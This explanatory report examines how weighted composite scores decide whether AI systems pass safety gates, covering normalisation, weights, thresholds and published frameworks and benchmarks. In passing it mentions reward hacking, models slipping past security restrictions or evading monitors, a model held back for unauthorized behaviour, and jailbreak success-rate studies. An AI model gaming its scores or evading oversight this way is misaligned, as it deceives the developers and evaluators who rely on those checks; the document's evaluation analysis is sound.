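# How fragile are weighted composite scores when they decide whether an AI system passes a safety gate?

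## What is a composite safety score, and how does it become a gate?

A composite safety score is a single number that summarizes the results of several safety tests on an AI system. Developers, buyers and public bodies test, among other things, whether a system would help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network, whether it tells the truth, and whether it stays within its instructions when it works alone. The results come in different units and seldom all support the same decision. Yet the decision is usually a yes or no, such as whether a company releases a model or a hospital buys it. One way to reach that decision is to put the results on a common scale, weight them, add them up and compare the total with a pass mark.

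Each of those steps involves a choice, and usually more than one option is defensible. A pass deserves less trust the more often other defensible choices would have turned it into a fail. Statisticians met this problem earlier in indices that compare countries or hospitals, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### From test results to one number

The standard reference on composite scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which Nardo, Saisana and colleagues wrote for the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). An *indicator* is one measured quantity that enters the score, such as the share of harmful requests that an AI model refuses. A composite indicator combines several of these into one index "on the basis of an underlying model", meaning a view of what the indicators jointly measure. The data may not support that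 view. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that AI models' abilities on two safety benchmarks, AHB and TruthfulQA, correlate at −0.56. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, so it is hard to say what an average of the two would measure.

*Normalisation* means converting indicators measured in different units to one common scale. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a procedure for judging whether the software that controls a robot is ready for deployment, starts from the success rate at grasping objects, the time per work cycle, the number of collisions, the success rate on unusual cases and the change against a baseline. Because a count can't be added to a time, the formula divides the grasping rate by 0.92 and caps the result at 1, scores the cycle time by its distance from a base time, and scores collisions as 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise. As a result,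 a robot that grasps 92% of objects gets the same score for grasping as one that grasps them all, and a robot that collides once gets the same score for collisions as one that collides fourteen times.

The *nominal weight* of an indicator is the weight written in the formula. *ROBOGATE* puts 30% on grasping, 25% on collisions, 20% on cycle time, 15% on unusual cases and 10% on the baseline comparison. According to the OECD handbook, weights are "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them, and this includes equal weights, which can hide the lack of a basis for choosing. The *effective weight* is how much an indicator drives differences in the composite score, and it can differ greatly from the nominal weight. If every system scores 95 on honesty, honesty doesn't contribute to the differences in their composite scores, however large its nominal weight.

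The *aggregation rule* is the way of combining the weighted indicators. It can be an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean (which multiplies the results instead of adding them) or simply the minimum, in which case the worst result is the score. The usual choice is the weighted arithmetic mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

Here xᵢ is the normalised result on indicator i, wᵢ is its weight and S is the composite score. Since the weights sum to 1, S stays on the same scale as the indicators. The same formula is widely used in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the study of methods for choosing or sorting options on several criteria at once. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, says the formula should be used only if the trade-off between any two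 criteria does not depend on the level of a third. Safety tests may well break that condition, because how many points of protection against cyber misuse one would give up for a point of honesty plausibly depends on how the system behaves when it acts on its own.

The formula also permits *compensation*, meaning that a good result on one indicator can offset a bad result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on AI that reads financial documents, describes the weighted sum as "transparent but compensatory". It is transparent because anyone with the results and the weights can check the arithmetic. But compensation can weaken a safety requirement. The designers of the *ROBOGATE* formula intended zero tolerance for collisions, yet a robot that hits something can still score up to 75 out of 100.

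### From a number to a decision

A *gate* is a rule that allows or blocks a step, such as release, purchase or certification, according to a result. The term is common in product development. *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System*, a handbook chapter on a widely used way of running such projects, describes a gate as the "go/kill" point after each stage, where senior managers decide whether the project continues. A composite gate replaces their decision with an inequality, or at least uses one to inform it. The system passes if S ≥ T, where T is the *threshold*, the minimum passing score.

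Many designs add a *floor*, a minimum score on a single indicator that a system must meet whatever its composite score. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that deploy AI, includes code for a gate with floors. A system passes if its weighted score is at least 0.8 and it gets full marks on safety compliance and factual correctness. Intent alignment and factual correctness each have a weight of 0.4, so without the floor on safety compliance, a system with full marks on those two would pass even if it failed the safety test outright.

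*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes an illustrative case in which a robot has a comfortable weighted mean of 857 but scores 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below the floor of 750. The robot gets only conditional approval, with closer supervision. British guidance on appraising public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, likewise has analysts reject any option below a minimum standard before they weigh the rest.

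### Three invented systems

The following example uses invented systems and scores. Each system is scored from 0 to 100 on four indicators: safeguards against biological misuse, safeguards against cyber misuse, honesty, and conduct as an agent, meaning how the system behaves when it carries out tasks by itself. The threshold is 80 and there are no floors.

| System | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Honesty | Conduct as an agent | S, equal weights | S, weights 20/20/30/30% |
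|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 81 (pass) | 80.8 (pass) |
| Q | 97 | 95 | 92 | 44 | 82 (pass) | 79.2 (fail) |
| R | 70 | 72 | 88 | 86 | 79 (fail) | 80.6 (pass) |

P and Q pass with equal weights, while P and R pass when each misuse indicator gets 20% and each of the others gets 30%. Both weightings seem reasonable. A company that offers a chatbot to the public might be content with equal weights, while one that plans to let the system run unattended has reason to give honesty and conduct more weight.

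The change moves five percentage points of weight away from each misuse indicator. Q loses 0.05 × (97 + 95) = 9.6 points and gains only 0.05 × (92 + 44) = 6.8, a net loss of 2.8. R loses 7.1 and gains 8.7. P's score hardly changes because its four results are nearly equal, so their average barely depends on the weights. P is still sensitive to the choice of threshold, and would fail under both weightings if the threshold were 82.

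Q has the highest composite score of the three under equal weights, but it also has the worst single result in the table, a 44 on conduct as an agent.

### Why a gate is not a ranking

Most work on the robustness of composite scores concerns rankings. Researchers usually recompute the ranking with other weights or scales and report its rank correlation with the original (1 means the order is identical). *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well a model's safety survives harmless retraining, tested nine variants of its formula this way and found correlations from 0.96 to 1.00, with the same top three each time. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, weights four groups of scores at 25% each, acknowledges that these weights are not empirically calibrated, and recommends that later studies check for rank reversals under at least three sets of weights.

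This check is largely the wrong one for a gate, where what matters is how far a score is from the threshold compared with how far it moves under other defensible choices. Suppose a stricter grader takes 1.5 points off all three invented systems under equal weights. The order is still Q, P, R and the rank correlation is exactly 1, but P drops from 81 to 79.5 and fails. Conversely, two systems far above the threshold can swap places and both still pass.

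*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) offers an example from another subject. It scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, and sorts them into tiers with boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. Switching to equal weights gave a rank correlation of 0.995 with the original and moved one jurisdiction to another tier. An extreme reweighting, with 30% on each of two categories and 10% on each of the other four, gave a correlation of 0.957 and moved ten. Nearly a third of the classifications changed in the second case, despite a correlation that most readers would find reassuring.

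The same thing happens on a much larger scale in the US government's star ratings for hospitals. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, recalculated the ratings of 3,339 hospitals with equal weights on the five domains of quality, where the official formula puts 22% on each of four domains and 12% on the fifth. The average hospital moved only 2.6 centiles in the ranking, but 24.5% of hospitals got a different number of stars. Almost all of these changes were upward. 31.3% of one-star hospitals and 35.8% of two-star hospitals gained a star, while 1.9% of five-star hospitals lost one. Categories can change while ranks barely move because the scores shift together relative to the boundaries. The 24.5% doesn't estimate how many results would change at a safety gate, because five star levels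 have four boundaries and a gate has only one. The share at a gate depends on how many systems score close to the threshold, and systems built to clear a known pass mark may well cluster there.

### Where fragility comes from

A *fragile result* is a pass or fail that changes under another defensible choice of scale, weights, aggregation rule or threshold, or when the test is repeated. The scale sets how many points an improvement is worth. The robot, for example, gains no points for grasping more than 92% of objects. The weights set which strengths count, and the choice between Q and R in the invented example depends on them. The aggregation rule determines how much a single bad result lowers the composite score. Q's 44 lowers it more under a geometric mean than under an arithmetic mean, and most under the minimum.

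Someone also has to choose the threshold, and this choice can matter more than the others. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 public code repositories for AI agents on an eight-level scale and found that the requirements for each level, rather than the scoring weights, determined the agents' levels. Measurement error is a separate problem, because repeating the same test on the same system can give a different result. When language-model judges in that study graded the same evidence a second time, agreement was decent, but 3 of the 30 repositories received a different level.

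Gaming means raising the score without raising the safety it is meant to measure. When the AI system does this itself, researchers call it *reward hacking*. A milder form can occur without dishonesty: Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) warn in *The problem with composite indicators* that a hospital rating dominated by a few diseases may shift effort toward those diseases and away from unmeasured ones.

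Analysts can put a number on most of this by recomputing the score under many alternatives and counting how often the result flips.

### Why anyone builds them

The OECD handbook lists several reasons to publish a composite rather than just the separate results. A composite summarises a complex reality for decision-makers, is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, and lets people follow progress over time. It shortens the visible list without discarding the underlying data. It also helps communication with the public and promotes accountability. For a safety gate, a composite turns many tests into one decision, holds two systems to the same standard, and lets an outsider check afterwards whether the developer kept to the rule. That check is meaningful only if the rule is fixed in advance, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calls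 for weights to be published before the evaluation starts.

The handbook's list of drawbacks is shorter, with six entries against nine. A badly built or misread composite can send misleading messages and invite simplistic conclusions. People can misuse it to support a policy they already wanted, and the choice of indicators and weights can become a political dispute. A composite may also disguise serious failings in some dimensions, such as Q's 44, and lead to poor policy by leaving out whatever is hard to measure. The handbook ties several of these dangers to a lack of transparency, but publishing the formula would not by itself keep Q from passing. The handbook also wasn't written with gates in mind. It presents composite indicators as a way to start a discussion, while a gate uses the score to decide whether a system passes.

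The handbook also describes a disagreement between "aggregators", who think a single summary figure captures something real and gets attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they find any weighting arbitrary. The non-aggregators have a strong case when the purpose is to inform, but a weaker one when somebody has to decide yes or no, because a manager who looks at four results and then approves a release has also weighed them, just without writing the weights down. Avoiding weights altogether would require a floor on every indicator and no composite. A small shortfall on one indicator would then be enough to fail a system. With a floor of 80 on each indicator, all three invented systems fail, and P fails by a single point on conduct as an agent.

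## Where do decisions about AI systems rest on composite scores?

Frontier AI companies mostly don't combine safety results into a single score. They set a separate threshold for each hazard and leave the release decision to people who look at all the results. Composite scores appear further from that decision, in industry grades, indices for buyers and research papers that propose deployment rules.

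### Release decisions at frontier developers

By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks for handling severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add protection. The hazards that come up most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. None of the nine combines hazards into a weighted score in the threshold definitions that METR quotes. NVIDIA, which is not among the nine, comes closest to combining factors, since its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy.

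Leaving out the detail, the usual rule is that a developer may release a model if, for every hazard h,

c_h < T_h, or the safeguards against h are sufficient

Here c_h is the model's capability on hazard h and T_h is the threshold for that hazard. A high result counts against the model, because these tests measure what it could help an attacker do. If a model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks, a low result in biology does not offset that.

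OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each hazard. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is at High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It is at Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI does not release a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at Critical needs safeguards even during development. Reaching a threshold for one hazard is enough to trigger its requirement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

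Deciding whether the safeguards suffice takes judgement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before public release (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the tests in more detail. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as its developers intend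 and how easily monitors could catch it if it didn't. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay records of coding work to see how the model tends to act. Public release requires more safety tests and a review of the alerts that monitors raised during internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. Neither news report mentions a weighted total or a numerical pass mark.

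OpenAI had already held a model back that autumn. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior. The company therefore weighed one quality against another, though not by a published formula. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November with three separate ratings, which EconoTimes lists as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risk, and High for AI self-improvement.

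OpenAI also keeps its evidence on alignment (how far a model acts as its developers intend) in separate parts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. The thresholds can change, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. The developer can therefore tighten or loosen the gate while a model is approaching it.

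Other developers differ mainly in how precise their thresholds are. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most. The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* sets two numerical criteria for deployment. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other. Microsoft uses verbal descriptions to class each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and argues that this is more flexible while the science is young. For example, "some assistance" to an expert working on a known weapon is medium, while "meaningful uplift" to somebody with a science degree is high.

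Regulation also favours separate thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, so a single composite score across all risks would not comply. California's SB 53 is less specific. It requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities, and these thresholds may have several tiers.

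Even the rating for a single hazard combines several results. To assess the biological risk of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much it helped novices, tested how well it automated steps in acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public biology benchmark. Someone then had to judge what these results meant together. That judgement may be as fragile as any formula, but without published weights outsiders can't measure how fragile it is.

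### Government and industry standards

China's rules for generative AI services rely more on numerical thresholds. The main document was TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), whose successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Providers use the assessment in these standards when they register a service with the regulator before offering it to the public. Under TC260-003, they draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Separately, the system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

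These requirements apply separately, with no composite score combining them. A chatbot that refuses everything meets the first refusal limit but fails the second. The 90% pass rate, though, is itself a weighted average across risks. The rule doesn't mention weights, but whoever assembles the question bank sets them by choosing how many questions cover each risk. If 3% of the questions are about one risk, a system can get all of them wrong and still score 97%.

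AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, gives chatbots one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each of 12 categories of hazard. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes these categories, which range from indiscriminate weapons to defamation and bad financial advice. To produce the grades, a group of specialised language models classes each answer as violating or not, and people check a small share of these verdicts.

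Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons compares a system's rate of violating answers with that of a reference system made from existing models:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

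Only the top grade has a fixed limit. Suppose the reference system gives violating answers 4% of the time and a chatbot does so 5% of the time, or 1.25 times as often. The chatbot is graded Good. If MLCommons later adopts a reference system with a rate of 3%, the same chatbot is at 1.67 times the reference rate and drops to Fair, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A contract that requires "Good" therefore has a threshold that can change. There is a case for this design, since the standard for acceptable behaviour ought to rise as the technology improves.

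Ghosh and colleagues want organisations to use the results for decisions such as whether a system is ready for deployment, but they warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The overall grade becomes a gate when a buyer or regulator requires a particular grade. Experts can also see the 12 separate hazard grades, so a buyer could instead require a minimum on each hazard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* adds that the test uses single artificial prompts and carries "significant uncertainty", which matters most for a system close to a grade boundary.

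### Indices that guide buyers

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index to help users and decision-makers choose among them. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common tricks. It measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. The second measure prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first.

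The composite is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the two rates, so refusals count for more. If the mean is arithmetic, the formula is

S = wR + (1 − w)H, with w > ½

where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, H is the rate of answers to harmless ones and w is the weight on refusal. How far w is above one half makes a large difference. Take two invented models, a cautious one that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, and a more helpful one with rates of 90% and 97%. At w = 0.6 the helpful model leads by 92.8 to 90.8. At w = 0.75 the cautious one leads by 93.5 to 91.75. They are level at w = 0.68. A model that refuses everything would score 60 in the first case and 75 in the second. Anyone who wants to turn the index into a purchasing rule needs the exact weight, since "refusal-weighted" describes both cases equally well.

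The choice of what to test also acts as a weighting, because any omitted risk has a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that nearly everybody condemns, such as help with cyberattacks, child abuse, and chemical or biological weapons. It deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This is a sensible start because it avoids the most contested questions, but a hospital that worries mostly about leaks of patient data would learn little from the score.

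The company tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models (those that anyone can download) locally and without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. This matches what a determined attacker could do in each case, but it creates another difficulty for buyers. If a firm plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, the published score is for a different system.

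Other indices also combine their results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a four-point scale like the one American universities use, and EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that weights each dimension equally. Such an index becomes a gate only if a buyer adds a cut-off.

### Research proposals with deployment advice

Researchers have gone further and attached advice on deployment to the number itself. The clearest case is the Composite Reliability Score (CRS), which Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, calculated for ten open models on five sets of questions. It has three components on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration (C) is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness (R) is the share of its accuracy that survives typing errors, paraphrases and hostile rewording. Uncertainty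 (U) is how well the model's doubts separate its wrong answers from its right ones. The score is

CRS = αC + βR + γU, with α + β + γ = 1

and the standard weights are one third each. A model with 0.8 or more has "high reliability suitable for deployment with minimal supervision". Between 0.6 and 0.8 it needs human oversight, and below 0.6 it is unsuitable for safety-critical settings.

Only one of the ten models, Mistral-8x22B, reached the top band, with a score of 0.81. Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights, one favouring calibration and one favouring robustness. They reported that the order of the top three and bottom three models stayed the same, and concluded that the score is stable. They did not report whether any model changed band under these weights. They reported that no model changed band only for a different check, in which they left out one dataset at a time.

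The published components make it possible to do the missing calculation:

| Model | Equal weights | Weights 50/25/25% | Weights 20/50/30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.807 (high) | 0.833 (high) | 0.791 (moderate) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.760 (moderate) | 0.780 (moderate) | 0.748 (moderate) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.753 (moderate) | 0.783 (moderate) | 0.743 (moderate) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.583 (low) | 0.568 (low) | 0.603 (moderate) |

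The weights are listed in the order calibration, robustness, uncertainty. With the emphasis on robustness, Mistral-8x22B still has the highest score, but it falls below 0.8, so the advice that it needs only minimal supervision no longer applies. Rounding in the published components can't explain this, since it could add at most 0.005. As with the hospital star ratings, the ranking held while a category changed. Mistral-7B also changes band, but rounding might explain that change. The other six models stay in the same bands.

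Some of the published scores also don't match their components. Mistral-7B's components average 0.583, which is in the lowest band, but the paper gives its score as 0.63 and calls it moderate. The scores of the two weakest models don't match either, but both models are in the lowest band by any calculation.

The top model's calibration result is harder to reproduce. The formula for this component is

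C = max(0, 1 − ECE/ECE_max)

where ECE is the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE_max is the largest such gap among the uncorrected models. The paper gives gaps of 0.031 for Mistral-8x22B and 0.062 for the worst model, which makes C equal to 0.50. After the best of the corrections that the researchers tried, the gap is 0.025 and C is about 0.60. The published value is 0.91. Unless Salla and colleagues averaged over the datasets in a way that the formula doesn't show, the model's CRS would be about 0.70 even with the correction. That would leave no model in the top band under equal weights.

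I would be wrong to read too much into one short paper, and its authors do call their normalisation and weights heuristic.

### How common composite gates are

Gates that compare a weighted score with a fixed threshold appear mainly in research. *ROBOGATE*, *AI Assurance* and *ARC* propose them for robots and company software, and the CRS does so for language models. Frontier developers' published thresholds work differently, as do the main alternatives now under discussion. One alternative is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats as a long-term aim. Another is a shared minimum standard for safeguards, like the one accompanying *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

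Composite gates are probably more common than published documents show. Developers may calculate internal totals that they don't disclose, and a purchasing department can turn any index into a gate by requiring a minimum score in a tender. Averages within a single test, such as the Chinese pass rate, are far more common than weighted scores across hazards, and they can also let good results in one area hide bad results in another.

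## How does putting different measurements on one scale change who passes?

Normalisation, the step that puts different measurements on one scale, can make whether a system passes depend on which other systems the evaluators happened to test. On other scales, the score barely changes even when a developer cuts failures by 90%.

### Four ways to scale a result

In the table, X is the raw result on one indicator and x is the normalised one.

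| Method | Formula | What it keeps | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | x = 100 × (X − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The order of the systems and the proportions between their gaps | Stretches small differences to fill the scale; one extreme result squeezes all the others together |
| Standardisation (z-score) | x = (X − mean) / standard deviation | The same, and gives every indicator an equal spread | Sets the group's average to 0, however safe or dangerous the group is |
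| Reference system | x = X / X_ref | How many times better or worse a system is than a known one | Changes when the reference changes |
| Fixed cap c | x = 100 × min(X/c, 1), or 100 minus this if lower is better | A score that doesn't depend on the other systems | Makes all results beyond the cap look alike |

Min-max is the most common way to put indicators on one scale, and standardisation is a popular alternative, according to *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011). Standardisation works less well when a few results lie far from the rest, as often happens with failure rates. Min-max leaves the indicators with unequal spreads, which alters their effective weights. No linear conversion gives indicators both the same range and the same spread, so the designer has to choose which to equalise.

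Sometimes it is best not to normalise. The OECD handbook points out that indicators already in the same unit, such as percentages, may not need it, and that converting them loses information. But sharing a unit doesn't make harms equally serious. Giving usable advice on nerve agents in 1% of answers is worse than defaming somebody in 1% of them.

### When a pass depends on who else was tested

Min-max normalisation needs a lowest and a highest value, and evaluators often take both from the group they tested, so adding a system can change the others' scores. Suppose a system has a raw score of 82 in a group that runs from 40 to 100. Its normalised score is (82 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 70 out of 100. If a system with a raw score of 0 joins the group, the first system's normalised score rises to 82, and it now passes a threshold of 80. Adding a high-scoring system can have the opposite effect.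 In a group that runs from 40 to 90, a raw score of 82 gives a normalised score of 84, but this drops to 70 if a system with a raw score of 100 joins.

The swings can be larger with several indicators. The next table uses min-max to scale each indicator for the three invented systems from the first section, with equal weights and a threshold of 80. The last column shows the results after adding a fourth system that scores 0 on every indicator.

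| System | Raw scores | Min-max, three systems | Min-max, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 81 (pass) | 42.8 (fail) | 87.7 (pass) |
| Q | 82 (pass) | 75.0 (fail) | 87.8 (pass) |
| R | 79 (fail) | 40.9 (fail) | 85.9 (pass) |

P's raw 81 on honesty becomes 0 in the middle column because it is the lowest of the three. Min-max stretches both the 11-point range in honesty and the 42-point range in conduct as an agent to 100 points. Somebody who used this scale would presumably pick a threshold other than 80, but any threshold from 43 to 75 passes only Q before the newcomer is added and all three afterwards.

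Standardisation has a similar weakness. The composite scores of a group always average 0, so if the rule is "better than average", at least one system passes and at least one fails unless all the scores are equal. This is true even if every system in the group is dangerous. In the invented group, Q gets 0.56, P gets −0.25 and R gets −0.31, so only Q, which has a 44 on conduct, passes.

Evaluators use group-based scales in risk reports. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scales each benchmark by min-max across the models it evaluated, then gives half the weight to general capabilities and half to domain-specific ones. This scaling is reasonable for comparing models within one report, but it would be a mistake to use it in a gate on dangerous capabilities, because a model's score could fall when a stronger model joined the group, even though the first model could help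 an attacker just as much as before.

The OECD handbook describes two remedies. The index builder can freeze the lowest and highest values at a starting date and accept that later results may land above 100, or recalculate the old scores whenever new data arrive. Freezing suits a gate better, because recalculation could turn last year's pass into a fail. The handbook also describes trimming, in which the index builder pulls the most extreme values in to a set percentile so that they don't dominate. Trimming makes more sense for an index of countries than for a safety gate, where the extreme result may matter most.

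### Scaling against a reference system

The AILuminate grades depend on a reference system. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same grade bands for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Its reference is the second-best of only three small models tested, judged on ordinary prompts without jailbreaks. Two of the ten systems originally selected had dropped out because a hosting service changed what it offered. If either was small, a different model could have become the reference, and the grades could have been different.

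One argument for using a reference system is that it cancels grading errors. Maple and colleagues needed this because their automated judges missed 16.4% of the violations that people had identified, and they flagged 37.9% of the safe answers. They acknowledge that errors don't cancel if they vary between systems, but even identical errors cancel only in part. If a judge misses the same share of every system's violations, the ratio of a system's violation rate to the reference's stays the same, but false alarms pull it towards 1. Suppose the reference violates the rules in 2% of answers and another system in 4%, which gives a ratio of 2 and a grade of Fair. If the judge catches every violation but also flags 5% of each system's safe answers, the measured rates are 6.9% and 8.8%. The ratio falls to 1.28 and the grade becomes Good.

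Ratios also depend on what the evaluator counts. If 2% of a system's answers are violations and the reference has 1%, the ratio is 2. If the evaluator counts acceptable answers instead, the ratio is 98% to 99%, or 0.99. The OECD handbook shows that units can also matter, using an index that includes temperature. Dividing by the best performer's value makes one country's index rise slightly over a year when temperature is in Celsius, but fall slightly when it is in Fahrenheit.

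Grades can also be absolute. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed bands so that people can interpret a model's grade without looking at the other 17 models on the dashboard. Users can also include a capability measure from another organisation's index in the grade. If they do, a revision of that index would change the grades.

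### Rare failures and the shape of the scale

All four methods in the first table are linear, apart from the cut-off at the cap. A linear scale leaves almost no room for differences between rare failures, and a logarithmic one gives equal credit for each tenfold reduction. For a failure rate f between 100% and 0.01%, the logarithmic score is

x = 100 × log(100% / f) / log(100% / 0.01%)

| Failure rate | Failures per million requests | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
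|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90.0 | 25 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99.0 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9 | 75 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.99 | 100 |

Suppose this indicator has a weight of 25%. On the linear scale, cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.225 points to the composite score, less than the 0.25 points gained by raising honesty one point at the same weight. On the logarithmic scale, the same cut in failures adds 6.25 points, enough to decide many close cases.

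The linear scale tracks the number of failures, which suits minor harms that simply add up. But where even a few failures are too many, every acceptable system scores between 99 and 100, and ordinary differences on the other indicators far outweigh the important differences in failure rate.

The logarithmic scale also requires an arbitrary choice. Zero has no logarithm, so the designer must decide which failure rate above zero earns full marks. A rate of 1% scores 50 if full marks start at 0.01%, but 67 if they start at 0.1% and 33 if they start at 0.0001%. The scale also gives the same 25 points for preventing 90,000 failures per million at the top of the table as for preventing 900 at the bottom.

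### A jailbreak score built on twelve models

A study from November 2026 shows several of these effects in one number. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent twelve language models 400 plain harmful requests each, then the same requests wrapped in published jailbreak templates. An appendix combines four sub-scores:

- how often the wrapped attacks succeeded
- how many replies neither clearly refused nor clearly complied
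- how many percentage points the wrapping added to the success rate
- how much more often attacks succeeded on cybercrime than on topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Pal scaled each sub-score by min-max over the twelve models, with 100 as the safest, and took the geometric mean.

Gemini-2.5-Pro was best on all four sub-scores, so min-max scaling gave it a total of 100, although 9.4% of the wrapped attacks on it succeeded. If a thirteenth model had resisted every attack, Gemini's first sub-score would have dropped to about 87. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0 because the total is a product, which a single zero sub-score reduces to zero. Min-max scaling always gives the worst model on each sub-score a zero, so at least one model in any group gets a total of 0, however safe the group is.

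Scores in the middle of the table also depend on which models are in the group. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 20. Without Qwen2.5-0.5B in the group, it would have the worst result on three of the four sub-scores, and its total would be 0.

The composite also counts one thing twice. Across the twelve models, the success rate of wrapped attacks and the increase due to wrapping correlate at 0.996, so half the weight goes to nearly the same information. The OECD handbook warns against removing indicators merely because they correlate, since they may measure different things. Here, however, the overlap is largely arithmetic, because the increase is the wrapped rate minus the plain rate, and the plain rates are low.

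A different scale would have reduced the overlap. Pal recommends using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, to compare the effect of wrapping. With the published log-odds figures, the correlation falls to about 0.81. The order of some models also changes. Wrapping added 20.6 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3, but the increases in log-odds are 1.91 and 2.01, a difference within the sampling error.

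Pal labels the composite "descriptive only" and doesn't propose it as a calibrated measure. The label is right, and anyone considering a pass mark for the composite should take it seriously.

### Fixed caps and missing results

*SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed caps so that a model's score does not change with the group of models it is compared with. It grades how well language models find security flaws in code. It has 35 indicators, and each of five roles, such as head of engineering, uses 12 to 16 of them with weights that add up to 80. The final score runs from 0 to 100, with an A starting at 75, a B at 60, a C at 50 and a D at 40.

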